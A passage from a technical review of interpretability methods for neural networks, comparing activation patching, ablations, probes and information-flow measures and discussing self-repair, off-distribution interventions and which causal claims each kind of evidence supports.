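They used this method to look for side effects of editing a model. One edit changed the weights of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome. For unrelated sentences that began with words from Wikipedia, the counterfactual text differed from the original by 10–15% in edit distance, the share of characters or tokens that would have to change. Of 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, only 54.6% placed it in Rome after the edit, and other details often changed too. This is good evidence that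 the edit did more than its makers intended, but the percentages also depend on the sampler, since one that preserved fewer tokens would make the same edit look less precise.

Most patching experiments avoid the problem by measuring logits or probabilities. This seems the better choice for studying a component, because the sampler's noise does not affect the measurement.

### Backup components

Even with the prompt and the metric settled, patching a component can show no effect because another component takes over its role. Anderson and colleagues interpret an effect close to zero as evidence that a component is not on a causal path to the output, but it may still be on one if the network has a backup for it.

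*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found such backups in language models. After the researchers disabled one layer of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, a later layer appeared to take over its function. As a result, two common measures of importance agreed much less than the researchers expected. The direct effect is how much a component contributes directly to the output, and the total effect is how much the output changes when the component is disabled.

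For example, suppose that the output is A + B, and that B is 1 − A, so B becomes active when A falls silent. If A is 1, B is 0 and the output is 1. Replacing A with 0 gives:

| Effect | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct (B stays at 0) | (0 + 0) − 1 | −1 |
| Indirect (A stays at 1, B becomes 1) | (1 + 1) − 1 | +1 |
| Total (B responds to A) | (0 + 1) − 1 | 0 |

Backups in real models are less perfect than this one. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a million tokens of its training data. The researchers replaced each head's output with its output on some other text, then compared the change in the logit of the correct token with the change in the head's direct effect. They averaged over the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, to study what the head normally does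 rather than noise. Many heads in the later layers had backups, but the repair was usually incomplete, and replacing a head still changed the logit by a small but noticeable amount. Searching for effects of exactly zero would therefore miss most self-repair, and keeping only the heads with large effects would discard many that contribute to the model's predictions.

Comparing the direct and total effects reveals a backup that responds to damage, but not a spare copy that is always active. In the earlier decoder that takes a majority vote among three copies, changing one copy has neither a direct nor a total effect, so the comparison shows no difference.

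Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual causation, from philosophy and computer science, covers both cases. A set of variables caused an outcome if changing them would have changed the outcome, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values, and if no smaller part of the set passes the same test. In the circuit where B responds to A, we can hold B at its actual value of 0, so A counts as a cause of the output being 1. In the majority vote, no single copy counts as a cause, but any two copies together do.

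Strobel and colleagues developed an algorithm to find all such causes among a network's input features. In 68.7% of their test cases, a prediction had more than one minimal cause, so naming a single cause would often have been misleading. Their method took at most three minutes per case for causal models with up to 28 variables, which have up to 23 trillion combinations of a possible cause and a set of variables to hold fixed. A language model has far more components, so for now researchers can apply the definition to only a few at a time.

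Whether to let a backup respond depends on the purpose. To explain how the network produced an answer on this run, a researcher should hold the backup at its actual value, because it did nothing during the run. A researcher who plans to prune the component should let the backup respond, as it will after pruning.

### Activations that no input produces

A patched activation may also be one that the network never produces by itself. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius r around the origin, and two inputs give the points (r, 0) and (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Grant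 and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates between runs will eventually produce a point outside the natural activations if they fill any shape other than a box aligned with the axes. They also tested three common intervention methods on trained models, and all three moved the activations away from their natural distribution.

Such a departure is often harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activations by a weight matrix, some changes to the activations cancel out and leave the layer's result exactly as it was. But a departure can also activate a part of the network that no natural input uses. Grant and colleagues construct a network with four inputs and three hidden units, which classifies an input as A if any hidden unit is active and as B otherwise. The hidden units, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative, compute:

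- unit 1: 0.75x1 + 0.25x2 + 0.5x4 − 0.5
- unit 2: x2 − 0.5
- unit 3: x1 + x2 − x3 − x4

Researchers often try to turn one class into another by adding the difference between the class averages, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) here. Applied to the two kinds of B input, this gives:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
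| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both patches change the class from B to A, but the first does so only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. The experimenter would conclude that the network distinguishes the classes by the difference between the averages, although this run provides no evidence of how it normally does so.

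The damage may also go unnoticed. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and an extra context variable. The patched input still gives A when the context variable is below 0.75, but it gives C between 0.75 and 1, where no natural input gives C. An experimenter who tested only context values below 0.75 would consider the patch safe.

One safeguard is to move each patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural activations from the intended class. In this example, doing so removes the change of class, which Grant and colleagues interpret as confirming that the unnatural activation caused the effect. However, the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the midpoint between the two natural A inputs. It activates none of the three units, and the network would classify it as B. A mixture of natural activations is therefore not necessarily natural, and the safeguard can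 remove effects for the wrong reason.

Their own remedy applies to distributed alignment search. This method learns a change of coordinates in which swapping a few coordinates between two runs has the same effect as changing one variable in a proposed program. Grant and colleagues add a penalty to its training:

loss = behavioural loss + ε × distance from the target activation

The target is the average of natural activations that have the variable values the patch should produce. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small ε brought the patched activations closer to the natural ones without reducing the method's accuracy. In an artificial task, training on a version of the penalty alone cut the distance between the natural and patched distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. Alignments with a smaller distance transferred better to classes outside their training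 set, and the distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on those classes.

That last result is the best practical reason to care about unnatural activations, but it comes only from the artificial task. Grant and colleagues also acknowledge that hidden parts of the network may still be active even when the distance is smaller, and that they have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

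Bleher avoids unnatural activations by changing the input. To silence a group of neurons, his method gradually moves the input so that all the active neurons in the group decline at the same rate, using the smallest movement that achieves this. The network computes everything else as usual. Some input produces every intermediate state, although that input might not resemble anything in the data. More than one path can silence the group, so the method uses the equal-rate and smallest-movement rules to select one.

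The other neurons don't stay fixed along this path, so the method measures something different from patching. In the earlier copy circuit, where only B feeds the output, patching A has no effect. But silencing A by changing the input changes the bit that A and B share, and so changes the output. The method would link A to the output, as mutual information does.

This also happens in Bleher's experiments on networks with seven or eight hidden neurons. In one network he designed by hand, the strongest links ran in both directions between a neuron in the second layer and the two neurons in the first layer that feed it. A later neuron can't affect an earlier one in a feedforward network, so the backward links can't be effects of the kind patching measures. They show which other activations would have to differ if the neuron had been silent. These links can help identify groups of neurons that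 represent a feature together, but they don't show what any of those neurons does to the output. Untrained networks produced structures about as large as trained ones, so a large structure isn't evidence that the network has learned something.

### Which claims the evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues set out which conclusions each common method supports, and which stronger ones readers tend to draw:

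| Finding | What it supports | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| A probe decodes a concept from a layer | The concept is decodable there | The model computes with the concept |
| A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations from a few features at a time | There is a compact description of the activations | These features are the only correct ones |
| Disabling a circuit changes behaviour on the tested prompts | This circuit matters under this way of disabling it | No other circuit could produce the behaviour |
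| Patching a component shifts the output on average | The patch is enough to shift the output | The output would not have occurred without the component |
| Adding a direction to the activations makes refusals more common | The direction can be used to control refusal | The model has a variable for refusal along that direction |

(A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe activations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once.)

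For the stronger claims, they call for evidence that rules out the alternatives, such as tests of whether a direction still works on other kinds of text and whether its effects combine as expected with those of other interventions. They consider counterfactual claims about single prompts largely unverifiable without further supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a claim about a named component, because one forward pass is enough to check whether a given replacement for that component would have changed the output on a given prompt. Their caution applies better to claims about concepts, such as the claim that the model would have refused if it had regarded the request as harmful, because the network's equations have no variable labeled "harmful".

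Nanda and colleagues proposed a pragmatic view in 2025, in which researchers should choose test tasks that resemble their real goal and judge a method by how well it performs on them, without asking whether it has found the true internal variables. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the test and fail at the real goal. They point to probes built on sparse autoencoders that stopped working when the data changed. The pragmatic standard is enough for using a method only under the conditions of the test, but not for predicting how the model will behave under new ones.

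Joshi and colleagues also ask whether researchers can construct tasks where the interventional and counterfactual answers provably differ. Sampling a single token is such a task. With either order of listing the tokens, A occurs on 70% of trials after one of the two prompts above and on 30% after the other. But if the noise stays the same, switching prompts changes the token on 40% of trials with one order and on all trials with the other.

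## Experiments that compare recorded information with the effect of interventions

Patching every component of a large network, let alone every group of components, would take too many forward passes. In a brain, an intervention may also be irreversible. Recordings would therefore be useful if they could predict which interventions will matter. The impossibility results show that no observational measure can do this in every network, but they don't establish how often such measures fail in the networks people train in practice.

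### From a classifier's accuracy to bits

To estimate mutual information in their 2021 study, Venkatesh and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the message M from the activations, and converted its accuracy on new examples into bits. If M is 0 or 1 equally often and the classifier is right with probability a, then Fano's inequality, which relates errors to uncertainty, gives

I(M; activations) ≥ 1 − H(1 − a)

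Here H(p) is the entropy of a bit that is 1 with probability p. An accuracy of 90% means the activations contain at least 0.531 bits about M, and an accuracy of 75% means they contain at least 0.19 bits. These are lower bounds because a better classifier might find more information in the same activations.

The choice of classifier matters a lot when the information is synergistic. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, can recover M from the relay circuit's two bits on at most three of the four combinations. An estimate based on its output would therefore be at most 0.19 bits, when the true value is 1 bit. Venkatesh and colleagues similarly had to use a nonlinear classifier on one of their datasets because a linear one did very poorly.

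M-information flow also requires conditional terms, which they calculated as differences:

I(M; X1 | X2) = I(M; X1, X2) − I(M; X2)

Subtracting one lower bound from another does not give a lower bound. Suppose that X1 adds no information to X2, and that the best possible classifier is right 85% of the time with X2 alone. A mediocre classifier might reach 85% with both variables but only 80% with X2 alone. The two estimates are then 0.390 and 0.278 bits, so X1 appears to add 0.112 bits. The difference can also be too low, or even negative, because an uninformative extra variable can make a classifier worse. Venkatesh and colleagues set negative values to zero. The flow is the maximum over all subsets, so it will also tend to come from the subsets with the largest overestimates.

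Good classifiers are also slow. The full analysis of one small network design took about eleven and a half hours with the nonlinear classifier. A shortcut that treats all variables as Gaussian and needs only their correlations produced the flows and the pruning results in under two minutes. But it doesn't give a bound, and its results were erratic on the dataset where the linear classifier had failed.

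### Pruning edges by their flow

Venkatesh and colleagues tested their measure on networks that handle two messages: the correct label, which the network should use, and a protected attribute, which it should not. They computed each message's flow on every edge, scaled by the size of the edge's weight. They then removed the edges one at a time and measured the change in accuracy and bias. Bias here means how accurately someone could guess the protected attribute from the network's output.

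The researchers used two datasets. One was synthetic and had three features, two of them strongly influenced by the attribute. The other contained records of 10,600 people from the 1994 US census. For the census data, the attribute was sex, and the networks predicted whether a person had a high income. The researchers selected the records so that two-thirds of the men and one-third of the women had high incomes. They trained 100 copies of each network design from different random weights. The smallest networks had three inputs and three hidden nodes.

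The following table gives the correlation between an edge's flow and the drop that followed its removal. A positive number means that removing edges with larger flows tended to cause larger drops. The last two rows come from a deeper network trained on images of handwritten digits, for which the researchers used the Gaussian shortcut.

| Network | Edges leaving | Label flow and drop in accuracy | Attribute flow and drop in bias |
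|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, one hidden layer | inputs | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| | hidden layer | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Census, one hidden layer | inputs | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| | hidden layer | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Census, two hidden layers | inputs | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| | first hidden layer | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| | second hidden layer | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Digits, five hidden layers of six nodes | hidden layers 1–3 | 0.11 to 0.19 | 0.04 to 0.09 |
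| | hidden layers 4 and 5 | 0.02 and −0.03 | −0.03 and −0.12 |

Larger flows mostly went with larger effects in the small networks, but the relationship was loose. A straight line explains 12% of the variance at a correlation of 0.35 and 59% at 0.77. In the digit network, the correlations were low and not consistently significant. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that removing a single edge from a network of that size is unlikely to change the output much.

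The closest agreement was for edges that leave the inputs. The flow on these edges is just the information in an input feature multiplied by a weight, so this agreement is weak evidence that the measure can find important nodes inside a network. The only strong result for hidden nodes comes from the first hidden layer of the larger census network. Venkatesh and colleagues attribute the poor results in the last layer to its two output nodes, which both encode the same yes-or-no answer, so cutting an edge to one leaves the other intact.

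The weighting is also a problem, because removing a large weight usually changes more than removing a small one. Some of the correlation would therefore appear even if the information part of the score were useless. Ranking the edges by weight alone would have been a good control.

Their other experiment partly avoids this problem because it includes pruning whole nodes, which they scored without using weights. They ranked nodes or edges by the ratio of attribute flow to label flow and gradually reduced the weights of the top-ranked ones. On the synthetic data, this lowered bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by about 2. When they reversed the ratio, accuracy eventually fell and bias rose. On the census data, choosing nodes at random gave results between those of the two rankings. The approach also worked on the digit network if they pruned enough nodes or edges together, even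 though flow hardly predicted the effect of any single edge.

### What probes can read and what networks use

Few researchers have computed M-information flow in a language model. Most use probes, which also measure what someone could learn from the activations. They then test whether removing or replacing the same information changes the output.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed properties such as parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model from Google, and measured how this affected its word predictions. How well a probe could read a property was not correlated with how much the predictions depended on it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained models on tasks that required a property such as verb tense and on tasks that did not. Probes could read the property about equally well in both cases.

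*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, gives three reasons for this gap. The probe may be detecting something else correlated with the property, later layers may never use the property, or the probe may be flexible enough to succeed by fitting noise.

Small models can rule out some of these explanations, because researchers know which variables the task requires. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to complete sequences of nested brackets. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent one that is still open. The activations also revealed how deeply nested each position was, and how far apart two brackets were in the nesting structure. The researchers removed the directions that encoded these two quantities,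 and separately stopped the second layer from attending to the correct open bracket. They measured accuracy on pairs of brackets at least ten positions apart:

| Intervention | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Remove the depth directions, in the harder versions of the task | none |
| Remove a few of the distance directions | close to none |
| Block attention to the correct open bracket | −96.7 points |
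| Block attention to a random position | −1.4 points |

Two of these interventions delete directions from the activations and the others block a route between positions, but the random block shows that blocking a route is not damaging in itself. The same pattern appeared in a similar model trained to match verbs with their subjects in simple English sentences. Both tasks depend on finding one earlier word or bracket, so the gap might be smaller in tasks that combine several variables.

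A more accurate probe can be worse at identifying what the network uses. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compares ordinary linear probes with ridge probes, which are trained with a penalty on large weights. In a network trained on sequences from a known random process, the ordinary probe recovered the hidden state almost perfectly, but moving the activations along its directions did almost nothing to the output. The best ridge probe had more than ten times the error in recovering the state, but moving the activations along its directions changed the output roughly as the true state predicted.

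Suppose that one activation equals M plus a little noise and the network uses it, while another equals exactly M/1000 and the network ignores it. An ordinary probe will multiply the second activation by 1,000 and recover M perfectly, but changing that activation has no effect. A ridge probe penalizes large weights, so it reads the first activation, which is noisier but does have an effect when changed.

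A probe can perform significantly better than chance even when removing the direction it finds has no effect on behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looks for a direction in a model's activations that marks capitulation, where the model flips its answer. The probes scored 0.632, 0.710 and 0.778 in three models. Removing the direction had no effect on behaviour in the first two models, although the first model's probe was significantly better than chance. In the third, it reduced flips by 4.8 percentage points. These results are consistent with the idea that only strong probes find usable directions, but three models are too few to set a threshold.

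*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports the clearest separation between the internal features that feed a probe and those that feed a model's next word. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, removing the features that feed only the probe changed its score but never changed the most likely next word. Removing those that feed only the output changed that word every time and left the probe's score almost unchanged. Some separation was expected because the researchers had sorted the features by tracing what they feed. The experiment shows that a probe and the output can rely on different features, but it doesn't measure how often a typical probe would mislead someone.

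### Models with known causes

Most of these studies judge a probe against an intervention on the network. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) instead generated the training data from a known causal model, so the researchers knew which concepts could influence the network at all. The data consisted of simulated images with 100 labelled concepts. Fifteen concepts influenced the images. The other 85 did not, but 60 of these were correlated with one of the fifteen. The researchers trained 90 networks on six versions of the data.

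They defined a concept's true importance for a layer as

variance of the average activation when someone sets the concept / total variance of the activations

The ICON method splits a layer's variance among all the concepts and the outcome. If two concepts could explain the same variance, ICON assigns it to the one that contributes more. A probe tests each concept separately, so any concept correlated with an important one also appears important.

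The researchers scaled each method's scores to add up to 1 and compared them with the truth, where an error of 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is complete disagreement:

| Layer | ICON | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| First of two hidden layers | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Second hidden layer | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

When the correlation between the irrelevant and important concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to the irrelevant concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12, while the importance that ICON assigned to them barely changed. But some of the probes' error comes from converting their scores to a common scale, because a probe's accuracy is not a share of variance.

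This is good evidence that an observational measure can avoid one common kind of false positive by considering correlated concepts together. But for the hidden layers, the benchmark's ground truth measures whether a concept influences the layer, not whether the layer's response affects the output. It also uses average activations, so it misses influences that cancel out on average. If a node computes M XOR Z and Z is equally likely to be 0 or 1, M's "true" importance would be zero. The benchmark therefore can't show how ICON would handle the circuits behind the impossibility theorem.

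Rane and colleagues also tested ICON on a skin-cancer classifier. They digitally added a microscope lens to some melanoma images, but only in the data used to examine the model, so the model could not have learned to rely on the lens. ICON assigned the lens less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, while the linear probe assigned it up to 12% as the lens became more strongly correlated with melanoma. For models trained on images with the lens, the importance ICON assigned it at the output rose to 43% as the lens became more common in the training data.

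In another test, a network predicted binge drinking from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where chance is 50%. ICON's results suggested that the network relied mainly on sex. The researchers then retrained it on data in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, and accuracy fell to 53.3%. The drop supports this interpretation, but that evidence comes from the retraining, not from ICON. The researchers describe ICON as observational and recommend separate tests of any concept it identifies.

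### Choosing which nodes to test

Recordings are most useful for deciding where to intervene first. A shortlist based on them can save time if it includes more influential nodes than a random selection would, even if some of its nodes are wrong. Venkatesh and colleagues propose this use for neuroscience, where researchers can record from many sites but usually intervene at only a few. Their comparison with random pruning supports the idea, though only for a very small network.

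Experiments on large models also provide some support. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) finds that removing the components with the most synergy reduces performance disproportionately. The paper ranks components by combining results for pairs, because decomposing the information of all of them at once is infeasible, as *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) explains. The ranking therefore has the weakness of any search restricted to pairs, and it concerns the components' own activity rather than a chosen message.

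Probes can also identify candidates to test by intervention. *H-Probes* (2026) uses them to find directions that encode distances within a hierarchy. In a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, removing these directions reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems more than removing the same number of random directions. Results on a benchmark of hierarchical reasoning were mixed.

Probes can narrow down where to intervene only if their results differ between candidates. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, probes that read all of a layer's activations were at least 99.9% accurate at every layer of both models, so they could not show where to intervene. A probe restricted to one direction was more selective. The researchers suggest searching with such single-direction probes first, because probing many layers takes much less compute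 than intervening on them.

Someone with access to the weights can do better by using gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which the output would change if an activation changed slightly, and a single backward pass calculates it for every activation. Because this calculation uses the network's functions as well as the recorded values, it is not an observational measure. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared gradients with observational measures on sparse autoencoder features, using four pairs of a language model and an autoencoder. When setting one feature to zero changed the output, gradients had correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, and linear probes in only 17–35%. The probes did worse than guessing, probably because a probe that reads only the last position predicts no change for a feature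 that is active only earlier in the text. Features chosen by gradient also had larger average effects on new prompts than those chosen by correlation or by probes.

In one example, Google's Gemma-2-9B model assigned a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that an observational method ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the feature it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The researchers chose this example after seeing the overall results, so it doesn't show how often a feature's rank fails to match the effect of removing it.

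Combining a probe with other recordings can also improve a shortlist. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) divides a probe for truthfulness into autoencoder features. Removing a set of features chosen using information about how active each one was changed the model's behaviour about three times as often as removing those most closely aligned with the probe's direction, but still in only 17.6% of cases.

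### Ruling nodes out

Using recordings to exclude nodes is riskier, because nobody will test a node left off the shortlist. As the gate example showed, a node can matter without carrying any information about the message. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a similar result in trained transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the positions that covered objects, yet replacing the activations there changed the model's answer. A shortlist based on probe accuracy would have left these positions out. In the final layer, probes read the count well from the same kind of positions, but replacing the activations no longer changed the answer.

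A probe may also fail because it is too simple, or because several nodes carry the information only together. To exclude a node using recordings, we would need to know that the probe was good enough, that we had tested the relevant combinations, and that the node did not act as a gate. We can't determine from the recordings whether a node acts as a gate.

An intervention with no effect is better evidence, but it can still mislead if it removes too little of the information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction does not test whether the network needs the information, because other directions may still contain it. In its experiments, one direction accounted for the whole drop in accuracy on a parity task, but on a bracket task some layers required several directions. Training a new probe after the removal can show whether the information is gone. *How Reliable are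 Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) reports that all the leading methods trade off removing a concept completely against leaving everything else intact. Changing a concept to another value was more reliable than deleting it.

Sharma and colleagues found almost no effect from removing depth and distance. But when they intervened on the part of the attention mechanism that determines which positions receive attention, they found signs that the model used these quantities to choose the right bracket. A small effect from one kind of removal therefore justifies giving a node low priority, but not calling it irrelevant.

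### Claiming an effect

As we saw with inputs that never occur together, recordings alone may not determine a node's effect on the output. Guo and colleagues prove this for a broad class of networks and for any score calculated from recorded activations and outputs. Suppose that two activations, a and b, are equal on every recorded prompt, and compare two possible output functions:

F(a, b) = b

G(a, b) = b + 5(a − b)

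The two functions agree on every prompt, because a − b is always zero. But if we raise a by 0.1 and leave b alone, F doesn't change and G rises by 0.5. Any other number could replace the coefficient 5, including a negative one, so the recordings don't determine the size or sign of the effect. The same argument applies whenever an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which the recorded activations never vary.

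In these experiments, nearly all of the change made by a typical intervention lay outside the directions in which the recorded activations varied. The prompts were compared in groups of at most eleven, with the same task, answer and length within each group. Eleven points can vary in at most ten directions, while a language model's activations have thousands. More prompts would add directions, but they would not cover a direction in which the network's activations never vary.

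Guo and colleagues also explain why a linear probe can predict the wrong effect even when the recordings cover the relevant directions. The output may depend nonlinearly on the activations, while the probe fits a straight line. The probe may also attribute to a feature the effects of other activations that usually change with it but stay fixed during the intervention. And if the intervention changes activations more on some prompts than on others, as setting a feature to zero does, the largest changes may occur on the prompts where the output is most sensitive to them.

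A causal claim requires an intervention, and the intervention must be implemented correctly. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two implementations of the same intended removal of an attention head, which changed the activations at different points in the layer. The measured effects had a correlation of only 0.057 across heads, and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common. The faulty implementation came from existing code, so the mistake is probably easy to make.

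*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tested whether the activations from which a probe could read a model's final answer, while the model was still writing out its reasoning, also controlled that answer. The planned intervention failed a test of whether it worked properly, so the researchers drew no causal conclusion from it. In a follow-up, they replaced the activations with those from a mention of another candidate answer. This often changed which candidate the model mentioned next, but it changed the final answer in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any intervention. The researchers did not conclude that the final answer was insensitive to these activations, because they had not decided beforehand how small an effect would count as none.
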